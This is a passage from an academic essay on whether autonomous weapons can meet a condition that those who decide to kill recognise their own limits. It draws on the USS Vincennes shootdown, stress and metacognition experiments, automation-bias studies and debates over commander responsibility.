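In August 2009 a platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Its leader, Ramos, recalls that intercepted radio messages showed enemy fighters tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

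Ramos was tired and under pressure, but he doesn't describe ignoring a warning. Every report he had supported the same conclusion. If the limits condition forbids his order, it probably forbids a lot of killing that the law of war permits. This objection to step 1 follows from Heller's complaint about the idealised soldier.

Ramos instead thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that a person should still have made the decision. His own case gives this view only modest support, because he fired after receiving unanimous reports, as an autonomous weapon might well have done.

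### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed some 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its own data, so investigators could compare what the instruments showed with what the crew believed. Rear Admiral Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found large differences:

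| | Recorded data | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending, with several recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft also use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside the airliners' corridor, over three miles from its centre line | Veering into an attack position |

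The military code probably came from another aircraft. A crew member had aimed the ship's interrogating equipment at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds, long enough to pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Once he announced an F-14 over the internal voice circuits, most of the team accepted it. A petty officer then kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence, who later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", passed this on without checking the console in front of him.

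One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be no threat. The captain of the Vincennes had said he would shoot at twenty miles, but he held his fire at that distance, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired at about ten miles, less than four minutes after he first heard of it.

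Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a turn so sharp that loose objects flew around the control room. It also reports that a sailor had looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved two time zones.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) says the crew were undoubtedly under stress. After consulting a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist about the possible effects, Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major role, and that the petty officer had apparently distorted information "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also concluded that the captain might not have fired if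 he had relied only on the system's data, but that nobody on board had been negligent or culpable.

The captain's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably did not decide the matter. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If the chairman was right, a calm crew might also have shot it down and killed the passengers.

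It is also not certain that stress caused the altitude error. *The Vicennes incident* examines whether the crew confused the computer's track numbers for two aircraft, and Fogarty's findings make this conceivable. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474 and then changed it to 4131, after which a British ship used 4474 for a military aircraft more than 100 miles away. During the crisis, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The military aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed some of the crew remembered. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have misread his console or called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

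Whatever caused the error, the consoles contradicted the spoken reports, and several people could have checked. On the responsiveness reading, the Vincennes case violates the limits condition more clearly than Ramos's order does, because the crew missed a plain sign. The captain's earlier delay suggests that he could respond to doubt, but he stopped doing so when he believed that waiting longer would endanger his ship.

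### Measuring self-assessment under stress

Investigators study disasters because something went wrong, so disasters can't show how often stress makes people worse at judging themselves. Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, looked for the effect in a laboratory. They had 120 Chilean students give a filmed talk and do mental arithmetic before three unfriendly judges, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in the students' saliva. They then chose 27 of the students, nine each with strong, medium and weak cortisol responses.

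A year later, each of the 27 did 320 trials of a visual task. In each trial, they saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and marked how confident they were in their answer. Halfway through the task, the experimenter came in and told them there was a problem with their responses.

All three groups were right about 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 84%. Stress apparently affected neither their first-order competence nor their overall confidence. But students with a strong cortisol response were worse than those with a weak one at telling which of their answers were right. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.78 in the weak-response group, 0.73 in the medium and 0.68 in the strong. Only the difference between the strong and weak groups was statistically significant.

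These students resemble the lookout who is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which vehicles she is getting wrong. Checking whether they were overconfident on average would not have revealed the problem. Their figures fall in roughly the same range as those of the language models in the satellite test, but the tasks are too different to rank people against machines.

The groups were small, and the students differed in how they react to stress, so some other difference between them might explain the result. Reyes and colleagues think this unlikely, because the groups had similar scores for anxiety as a personality trait and the strong responders showed physical signs of stress during the task.

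Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020), in *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, tested the hormone directly by giving 22 men 20 mg of hydrocortisone, which is synthetic cortisol, and 24 men a placebo, without telling them which they had received. The men then did a similar visual task in five blocks. In the first three, those who had taken the drug were worse at judging their own answers, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how well they did the task. The difference was not significant in the last two blocks. The drug did not worsen the men's performance or make them feel more stressed.

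That last result suggests that soldiers may not notice when stress has impaired them. An archer can learn not to shoot when her hands tremble. But if cortisol can weaken self-assessment without any feeling of stress, a soldier cannot take feeling calm as evidence that she is judging her own limits well.

Later evidence is mixed. *Hot metacognition* measured how well people judged their own memory before and after acute stress, and found no overall change. Those who reacted most strongly to the stress did get worse, which fits the earlier results. People who had lived through traumatic events and suffered intrusive memories showed no impairment. So the effect may depend a good deal on the person and the task, and the evidence doesn't support a general claim that stressed people don't know their limits.

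### Recognising an interrogator

Military survival schools come closer to war. American service members spend days evading capture and then enter a mock prisoner-of-war camp, where instructors interrogate them. In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) tested whether trainees could later identify their interrogators. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource*, nearly seven in ten trainees picked the wrong person after a high-stress interrogation. Those who were absolutely certain were no more likely to be right than those who expressed some doubt.

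A follow-up is even closer to the problem of the drilling rig. Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013), in *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, studied 861 navy and marine personnel. Each trainee had faced an interrogator for about half an hour in a lit room, under orders to keep eye contact. About an hour later, a researcher visited 85 of them in their cells, showed them a photograph of a different man and asked questions such as whether their interrogator had given them a blanket. After their release, the trainees looked at nine photographs, none of which showed anyone who had interrogated them. In some conditions, more than half of those who had seen the misleading photograph identified the wrong man.

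The trainees knew they could answer "not present" and reject every option, which a bare classifier cannot do, but many still chose one. However, the experiment tested the effect of misleading information, not stress. All the trainees had been under stress, so the experiment cannot show how many calm people would have made the same mistake.

Both experiments also concern memory, whereas a soldier deciding whether to fire must usually judge what is in front of her. Researchers disagree even about how stress affects memory. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* pooled 27 tests of identification and 36 of recall, and found that high stress made both worse, with an effect size of −0.31, which is usually considered small to moderate. But *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* notes that basic memory research and eyewitness research disagree about the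 effects of stress during the event itself. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* says that the evidence permits no strong conclusion, because such stress can improve memory, impair it or make no reliable difference, depending on the circumstances.

### How close the experiments come to combat

In the visual tasks, an error harmed nobody. The survival school is much more realistic, since its interrogators slap trainees, punch them in the abdomen and slam them against walls. Morgan and colleagues report that the interrogation raises cortisol and another stress hormone above the levels found in people making their first night landing on an aircraft carrier or their first skydive. But the trainees still know they are on a course, and none of them has to decide whether to shoot.

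These experiments may understate the effect of combat, which is more frightening. But soldiers practise their tasks, whereas the students had never seen the striped patches before, and training might protect a soldier's self-assessment even if it does not remove her fear. It is not obvious that experience of danger protects against stress, since *Correcting myths* reports a strong consensus among experts that police officers are no less affected by acute stress than other people, although many members of the public believe otherwise.

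Stress may also prevent people from noticing that there is anything to assess. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, argue that acute stress affects attention, and that failures of attention can make people miss something unusual in a complex scene. A frightened soldier watching for a rocket launcher might never look at the drill bit that shows the vehicle is a rig. But Wulff and Thomas note that nobody had studied stress, attention and witness memory together, so this mechanism is plausible but not directly tested.

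None of these experiments measured whether soldiers in combat can tell which of their identifications are wrong. They support the claim that self-assessment can get worse under stress even when performance does not, but they don't show that soldiers lose the ability altogether. In the 2015 experiment, even the students with the strongest cortisol response did clearly better than chance.

### Experts outside their expertise

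Knowing one's own limits is hard even without stress. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a leading critic of expert intuition, and Klein, one of its leading admirers, agreed that skilled intuition develops only where there are reliable cues and people have had enough chance to learn them. A nurse may sense that a baby has an infection before a blood test shows it, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick babies. But people can't tell from the feeling of being right whether an intuition comes from skill.

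As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He called this confidence the "illusion of validity".

They also observe that most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that seem to belong to the same job. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at detecting fraud. Someone with a long record of success can therefore move from tasks they do well to tasks they do badly without noticing. A sniper who is excellent at identifying armoured vehicles may not be very good at identifying civilian ones.

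They add that confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together rather than how good it is, so weak but redundant evidence can make people too sure. This may help explain Ramos's mistake. He had three sources, but the snipers and the machine-gun team may have been looking at the same movement, and the radio messages had led everyone to expect the enemy. If so, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The same thing clearly happened on the Vincennes, where several people repeated an identification that came from one reading.

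Kahneman and Klein accept that experts can sometimes know their limits, and they count the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of genuine expertise. But they also regard self-monitoring as deliberate mental work, which suffers when people have other demanding tasks. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had to question their first impression while fighting several boats.

People may be able to get better at recognising their own limits under stress. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) describes a model of how experienced decision-makers cope with novelty, using naval officers as the main example. The officer first recognises a familiar pattern. If there is time and enough is at stake, she then checks her reading for missing information, conflicting evidence and assumptions that might be false, and looks for new information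 or revises her assumptions. The model was meant to guide training as well as to describe what good officers do.

On the Vincennes, an officer who had learned this habit could have asked why an attacking fighter would not be using its radar, whether anyone had checked the altitude, and whether airliners always fly along the centre of their corridor. She could have asked all this without already knowing that she was mistaken. The habit could also help with a kind of vehicle she has never heard of, because she may notice that a supposed launcher has hoses and a pump even if she can't say what it is.

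Freeman (1998), in *Critical Thinking in Tactical Decision Making*, contrasts this approach with classical decision theory, which requires a complete model of the possibilities at the start and so discourages people from developing new hypotheses as they learn more. This requirement is close to the closed-world assumption. A soldier who considers only the possibilities in her briefing has the same problem as the classifier, but she can abandon those possibilities and consider others.

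### Having an ability and using it

Step 1 requires that whoever decides to kill *can* recognise a limit. A defender may answer that soldiers, unlike the bare classifier, have this ability even though they sometimes fail to use it, just as a pianist who plays a wrong note can still play the piece.

How much this helps depends on what the ability includes. Sosa's drunk driver keeps her skill but is not in shape to use it. If step 1 requires only the skill, it is too weak, because a sniper too drunk to notice that a vehicle is unfamiliar still satisfies it. If step 1 also requires being in shape to use the skill, an exhausted platoon may fail it after twenty hours of fighting, and the objection to step 1 returns.

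A defender of the limits condition could require soldiers to be in good enough shape to respond to most plain signs. The laboratory results are compatible with this requirement, because they show that the ability weakens but does not disappear. But the condition then becomes a matter of degree, and it has to be applied to machines in the same way. A general-purpose model that declines to answer one unanswerable question and misses altered data in the next also has an ability that it sometimes fails to use. Occasional failure does not automatically disqualify the model if it does not disqualify the soldier.

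The people at risk have still less reason to accept the distinction. A drilling crew gains nothing from a soldier's ability to recognise their rig if she is too frightened to use that ability when she fires. Their safety depends on how often she would recognise the rig in the conditions in which she will actually encounter it. A defender can still say that human abilities are broader and cope better with unforeseen situations. That may well be true, but it concerns how often people and machines fail, and in what kinds of case, rather than which of them has the ability.

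### Excuses

The defender can also accept that some of these killings were impermissible but argue that the people who carried them out had an excuse. An action is justified if it was permissible. It is excused if it was wrong but we should not blame the person who did it, perhaps because of fear, exhaustion or a mistake that almost anyone would have made. On this view, step 1 implies that the attack on Flight 655 was wrong, but not that the crew were to blame.

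Separating culpability from justification seems a reasonable way to keep the condition, and it makes the result less shocking than it first appears. Fogarty's finding that nobody was culpable does not settle whether the attack was justified, although he also called the captain's decision prudent, which sounds more like a justification. Even with this distinction, if the condition applies strictly, it was also impermissible for soldiers to kill when they were in no state to recognise their limits but happened to hit the right target, and war contains a great many such killings.

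Excuses also apply to acts already done. Stress may excuse a frightened petty officer who had seconds to speak, but it is a much weaker excuse for a commander who decides in advance, without that pressure, to keep the same people on duty for thirty hours. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is in a similar position. The munition feels no fear or exhaustion that could serve as an excuse, and if the commander knew that it could not recognise a drilling rig, that inability does not excuse the launch.

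A defender of the limits condition must apply it to decisions about deploying soldiers as well as weapons. If it forbids launching a munition that cannot recognise unfamiliar vehicles, it also forbids posting soldiers who are too tired to recognise them. Armies already rotate sentries and limit pilots' hours for practical reasons. Under the limits condition, such rules would also be part of what makes it permissible for soldiers to kill.

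### One blind spot in every copy

Soldiers differ, whereas every munition of one model normally runs the same software. Devitt expected people to demand more of a weapon than of a soldier for this reason. Suppose ten patrols each meet one drilling rig, and each has an independent 30% chance of attacking it. On average they attack three, and the chance that they attack all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If the patrols are replaced with ten identical munitions, and there is a 30% chance that their software mistakes this kind of rig for a launcher, the average is still three, but the chance that they attack all ten is 30%.

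The copies are therefore no worse on average, but they make a massacre far more likely. They are also useless as checks on one another. If two independent soldiers must agree before either fires, the chance of attacking a given rig falls from 30% to 9%. Two identical munitions with the same view of the rig would make the same decision every time, so the chance would stay at 30%.

Real soldiers are less independent than this because they talk to each other, train together and follow the same orders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs noted that three other members of the Vincennes's crew supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. The crew were also following guidance that classed every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist later ordered to be corrected. A written rule can give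 every ship in a fleet the same blind spot. Differences between people protect civilians only if a doubt reaches whoever is about to shoot. The captain of the Sides judged the airliner correctly, but his judgement did not stop the Vincennes from firing.

Copying also has an advantage, because once engineers have found and corrected an error, they can correct it in every munition, perhaps overnight. An army takes longer to change what all its soldiers notice, and soldiers who learn a lesson eventually leave. Engineers can also give a weapon the same test thousands of times. If it makes no mistakes in about 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate in such trials is below one in 1,000. A soldier couldn't go through 3,000 equally frightening trials, because she would get tired or used to them.

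Engineers can correct only the errors they discover, and they may not discover that the software misidentifies drilling rigs until weapons have hit several on the same morning. A correction can also make the software worse at something else, as happened when Li and colleagues trained a network to express uncertainty. And however often engineers repeat a test on known kinds of vehicle, they learn little about how the software will handle kinds left out of the test.

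### After the first shot

People can sometimes notice a mistake in time to limit it. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call and his stomach dropping, and he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. A loitering munition that dives on a rig cannot notice its mistake afterwards, because it destroys itself on impact. Unless another aircraft or a person sees the wreckage, the next munition will attack the next rig.

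This is an advantage where soldiers fire a few shots at a time, but only if they can see or hear the result. The Vincennes's two missiles took 21 seconds to reach the airliner, and nobody on the ship could see what they had hit. About 25 minutes later the ship reported shooting down an F-14. More than nine hours after the attack, when its superiors already knew that an Iranian airliner was overdue, it again reported a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet. Stress alone can hardly explain an error that lasted so long. The crew had formed a coherent account of what happened and apparently still believed it after the emergency ended.

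Designers could give weapons this ability too. One munition could record what happens after another strikes, and the system could hold back the rest if people run from the wreck with water hoses instead of weapons. The software would again have to recognise that something unexpected had happened, and even a perfect version would not help the crew hit by the first strike.

### Certifying weapons against human performance

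If the comparison depends on how often people and machines fail, it makes sense to measure both. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, proposes this in her 2019 Technology and Society article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. She would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification". Senior people would still certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. A weapon that has to find moving or unexpected targets would also have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target and responding when the situation changes.

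Cummings argues from cases in which human control did not prevent disaster. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A controller in a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller beside him who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the attack. In 1999, an American bomb aimed at a Yugoslav warehouse destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates.

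The cases call for different remedies. The embassy was a fixed target, which planners had days or weeks to check, and the bomb hit where they aimed it. Cummings thinks machines already do better than pilots against such targets. The Black Hawks were moving, and the pilots who shot them down had little time. She thinks autonomous weapons might one day do better against moving targets too, and that armies would then be obliged to use them. But she considered the computer vision of 2019 far too unreliable, partly because it failed on ordinary vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus on its side, and vehicles often lie on their sides in battle.

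Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, says that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make soldiers' decisions less reliable, but still wants people to verify lethal actions. This may be sensible if people and machines make different mistakes. But a person who is as stressed as the crew of the Vincennes, or who trusts the machine too readily, may add little.

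Cummings admits engineers do not know how to test these systems for every kind of error, or how to predict when one will misidentify an object. She hopes further work will solve this. Her standard also requires measuring how well soldiers do in similar circumstances, which cannot be done by testing students in a laboratory. Examiners could run soldiers and weapons through the same realistic exercises, with tired soldiers and vehicles that neither the soldiers nor the weapons had encountered before. They would need to keep those vehicles secret from the designers and change them for each new test.

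If examiners looked only at the overall error rate, they could still approve a weapon like A, which does well on familiar vehicles and fails on strange ones. To test the limits condition, examiners would have to count separately how often the soldiers and the weapon hold fire when they meet something unfamiliar, and how often they hold fire without good reason. If the weapon did better than the soldiers on both counts, opponents could no longer object that it was worse at recognising its limits, and would need a different argument for forbidding it, such as the dignity objection. If it did worse, the mistakes that frightened soldiers also make would not be a reason to launch it.

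## Whether the commander's knowledge can stand in for the weapon's

Comparing a munition's record with a soldier's treats the munition as if it decided whom to kill, which many defenders of autonomous weapons reject. They see the munition as a tool, like a bullet. A bullet cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, but nobody concludes that all shooting is impermissible, because the person who fires has to make that distinction. On this view, step 3 is false and the limits condition applies to the commander, who must know what the weapon can recognise and use it only where it will encounter nothing else.

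A bullet, however, goes roughly where the rifle points, usually at something the shooter has seen, whereas the munition may attack a vehicle that nobody has looked at. So this reply works only if what the commander knows before launch can substitute for seeing the target.

### A weapon, a place and a user

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, opposes giving a weapon a single reliability score. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a forest, and more often still in a swamp or a sandy desert. The user matters too, because a trained marine will clear sand from the breech. Wood therefore asks whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it.

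Wood applies this to anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source in view and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If such a missile hits a civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed. Wood says it was "negligently used", because somebody fired it where civilians were also transmitting. By the same reasoning, a commander who knew the munition's three categories and sent it over a road that drilling crews use would be at fault, and the munition would have behaved as expected.

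Wood also points out that the user is rarely one person. A robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and its reliability would depend on how well they understood its limits. Dividing the knowledge among several people can make those limits harder to know. The munition's engineers know that its training pictures show only tanks, launchers and supply trucks. An officer in the valley may know that a charity is drilling wells there. Neither fact is alarming by itself, so somebody has to put them together before the launch.

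In Wood's example of a permissible use, an army sends a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench, and confines the system to that trench and to a short period. He argues that shelling a purely military position requires no further judgements while the shells are falling, and that the same arguably holds for drones that clear it.

For civilians, this seems right. The commander doesn't have to imagine every sort of person who might be in the trench, because she has good grounds for thinking they are all enemy soldiers. But some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender. A shell can't avoid them either, but the gunner is usually too far away to see them. A machine that moves along the trench may have a man with his hands up in front of its camera, and it seems much worse to send something that will shoot him anyway.

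Wood also thinks the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, not between weapons and soldiers. Cummings's certification tests would then have to include the officer who chooses where to send the weapon, since a good officer might keep a mediocre weapon out of situations it can't handle.

### What a commander should have known

Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* gives the fullest defence of placing the responsibility on commanders. It relies on the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders answer for some of what their subordinates do. After the Second World War the Allies executed the Japanese general Yamashita for failing to prevent his soldiers' atrocities in the Philippines. The Yamashita standard covers what a commander should have known as well as what he knew.

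Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her and her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman partly blames Green's superiors because they kept him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not kill discriminately. Someone who launches a weapon she knows cannot discriminate is similarly at fault.

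However, Green's superiors had plenty of warning, whereas the commander of the munition may have excellent test results and no hint that drilling rigs are a problem. If she made reasonable enquiries, she would probably not be culpable under the Yamashita standard, but the crew would still be dead. Schieman answers Sparrow's worry about responsibility by showing that there is usually somebody to hold responsible, but that person may not have been able to recognise the weapon's limit.

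Simple weapons make the commander's task easier. Schieman describes Captor, a US Navy mine from the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It could do nothing else, so the navy could control the risk largely by choosing when and where to lay the mines. Commanders already restrict soldiers' fire by time, area, type of target and phase of the operation, and Schieman expects them to apply the same restrictions to more sophisticated weapons.

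He also thinks the "burdens of foresight and competence" will grow heavier. The hardest case for him is a machine that behaves intelligently in most situations but misses something morally important. He compares such machines to teenagers, who may legally do some adult things before others, and advises commanders to assume a weapon is less capable than it looks.

This creates a problem for general-purpose models, because nobody can list what a large model will fail to recognise. The old classifier had only three categories, which anyone can learn in a minute. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, add that people can usually judge what another person can do, but this skill does not carry over to machines, which fail in distinctly non-human ways. A more capable weapon may therefore make fewer mistakes and still be harder for its commander to vouch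 for.

### Foreseeing what nobody has seen

The commander doesn't always need to foresee kinds of vehicle that nobody has thought of. If she has good grounds for believing that no civilian vehicle of any kind will be on the road, that belief covers drilling rigs whether or not she has heard of them. The trench example works because she has grounds of this kind there.

Suppose she has observers watch a road for 100 hours, and they see only tanks, launchers and military supply trucks. If other vehicles turn up at random and at a steady rate, she can be 95% confident that this rate is below about 0.03 an hour. The chance that at least one will appear while the munition is in the air for *t* hours is then at most

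1 − exp(−0.03*t*).

This limit is about 1.5% for a half-hour flight and 26% for a ten-hour flight. If the munition covers ten such roads for ten hours, and she knows no more about the other nine than about the first, the limit rises to 95%. The true chance could be much lower, but she has no evidence that it is. To be as confident about the long flight over ten roads as about the short flight over one, she would need each road to have been empty of civilians for 20,000 hours, or more than two years.

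Even then, the traffic would have to stay the same. If fighting closes one road, farm machinery may start using another. Conditions can also change after launch even if no new vehicle appears. Wood notes that a sandstorm can make a weapon highly unreliable when it was highly reliable an hour earlier. He takes this as a reason to rely on competent users, but even a competent user can respond to the sandstorm only if she learns of it and can still call the weapon back.

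### Short and long leashes

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) uses the case of weapons that cannot recognise surrender to examine how much the time between launch and impact matters. He assumes for the sake of argument that these weapons can tell military targets from civilian ones.

A weapon on a "tight leash" travels fast or over a short distance and chooses among a few targets that somebody is watching when it is launched. Sparrow compares this to firing a torpedo, which can take as long as forty minutes to reach a ship. He thinks that if the crew surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked that the ship was a legitimate target and had no sign that the crew was about to surrender.

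A weapon on a "long leash" may search for hours or months and attack targets that nobody singled out. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine with orders to attack all military shipping in a wide area. One could argue that the commander may launch it if the chance of hitting a surrendered ship is low enough, and accept responsibility for the result. He raises two objections to this:

- The duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person who is about to die. An estimate that the weapon will seldom hit surrendered ships would not then be enough, because nobody has checked whether this ship has surrendered.
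- The law forbids ordering that there be no survivors. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may not intend to kill people who give up, but she leaves them no safe way to do it.

Sparrow adds that if launching such a weapon counts as attacking everything it might hit, then the chance of having attacked someone who has surrendered grows with the number of possible targets, however good the weapon's sensors are. He is undecided. He sees the case for accepting a very low risk, but still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch something that might strike months later, regardless of whether its target has surrendered.

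The leash matters at least as much for drilling rigs. On a tight leash, a person sees the vehicles before launch and may notice that one has hoses and a pump. She then applies her own second-order competence to that vehicle, and the munition is a tool that carries out her decision. On a long leash, she decides what sort of thing to attack, and the classifier decides which things are of that sort. Killing the drilling crew is a mistake in the classifier's decision. Step 3 is therefore false of a tightly leashed weapon, but it seems true enough of one that circles over a road for hours, as loitering munitions are designed to do.

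A defender can still say that the commander meets the limits condition if she has good grounds to think that nothing unfamiliar will appear. The condition already allows this exception for the Phalanx at sea. Wood's trench also qualifies, at least for civilians, but a road in an inhabited valley does not.

### A weapon that reports its limits

If the commander cannot foresee everything, the weapon might alert her when it meets something it cannot handle. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to build systems of this kind in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. In the programme's announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), its manager, Jiangying Zhou, described a machine that could indicate to its human partner where it does well and where it lacks experience.

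Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two driverless cars on a rainy night. One reports that it can tell a person from an inanimate object with 90% accuracy in such conditions, and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts. This information would be useful and would probably favour the second car. But both accuracy figures apply only if whatever is on the road is either a person or an inanimate object, so they don't cover a deer.

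According to StratML, DARPA awarded four contracts under the programme, worth $20.9 million in total, to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstrations. DARPA's *CAML* now lists the programme as complete.

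*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports that by the second year, BAE Systems had trained a neural network to estimate a simulated car's distance from obstacles, using 40,000 artificial images with varied weather and light. A second system then learned which conditions affected the network's performance, and identified over 95% of them. It also predicted which of several internal patterns of activity the network would use, and was right 90% of the time. Its predictions of performance scored 80% when it used only a short summary of the conditions and 99% when it used all the detail it had.

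Such a system could warn an operator that the network is likely to misjudge distances in the dark, and suggest a different course of action. That would be valuable on a munition, whose classifier may also fail in the dark. But the training images included darkness, and the reported scores measure how accurately the system described the effects of familiar conditions. They don't show that it would detect an unfamiliar object. The more complicated description also scored higher, so a commander who wanted a short, readable report would have got a less accurate one.

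*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) addresses changes that occur after launch. In a simulated delivery task, a robot compared its observations with its model's predictions and reassessed its chances of success when the two diverged. If a munition's model predicted that a launcher would fire and drive off, the munition might lower its confidence that a vehicle was a launcher when the vehicle stayed put for an hour while its crew laid out hoses. But the munition would need a model of how launchers behave, and it would have to keep watching instead of diving at once.

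Israelsen and colleagues warn that a machine's assessment of its competence may be wrong, and that such errors are generally hard to detect. So a weapon that reports its competence to an operator still needs second-order competence. The operator can only answer the questions the weapon sends her, and whether it sends one depends on the same kind of novelty flag that missed 60% of unfamiliar objects in the tests on photographs.

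### Whether the operator would disagree

When a question does reach the commander, she must be willing to overrule the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for it. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

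How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. An operator who has taken a short training course might be in the most trusting group.

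These rates include switches to correct advice, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Hearing that their adviser had been extensively tested made the cadets nearly twice as likely to switch, but made almost no difference to the public. Military training may therefore help, although the study cannot prove that it caused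 the differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds. The paper describes them as rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their number is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice. Many of these "rejections" may therefore be cases where someone kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

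For the drilling rig case, the most important limitation is that the test allowed only two answers. Every aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so an airliner like Flight 655 would have had no correct answer. The experiments show how people weigh advice between known categories, but not whether an operator who is told that a vehicle is probably a launcher would think to say it is something else.

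More accurate weapons might make this harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has approved 500 correct identifications of launchers has little reason to expect that the next supposed launcher is a rig.

### Lost links and short decisions

An operator also needs a working radio link and enough time to respond. Sparrow notes that autonomous weapons are attractive largely because they can fight without communications and react faster than people. A weapon that required an operator's approval for every attack would lose both advantages and would no longer count as autonomous. If it required approval only when its confidence estimate was low, it would still attack without approval when that estimate was wrongly high.

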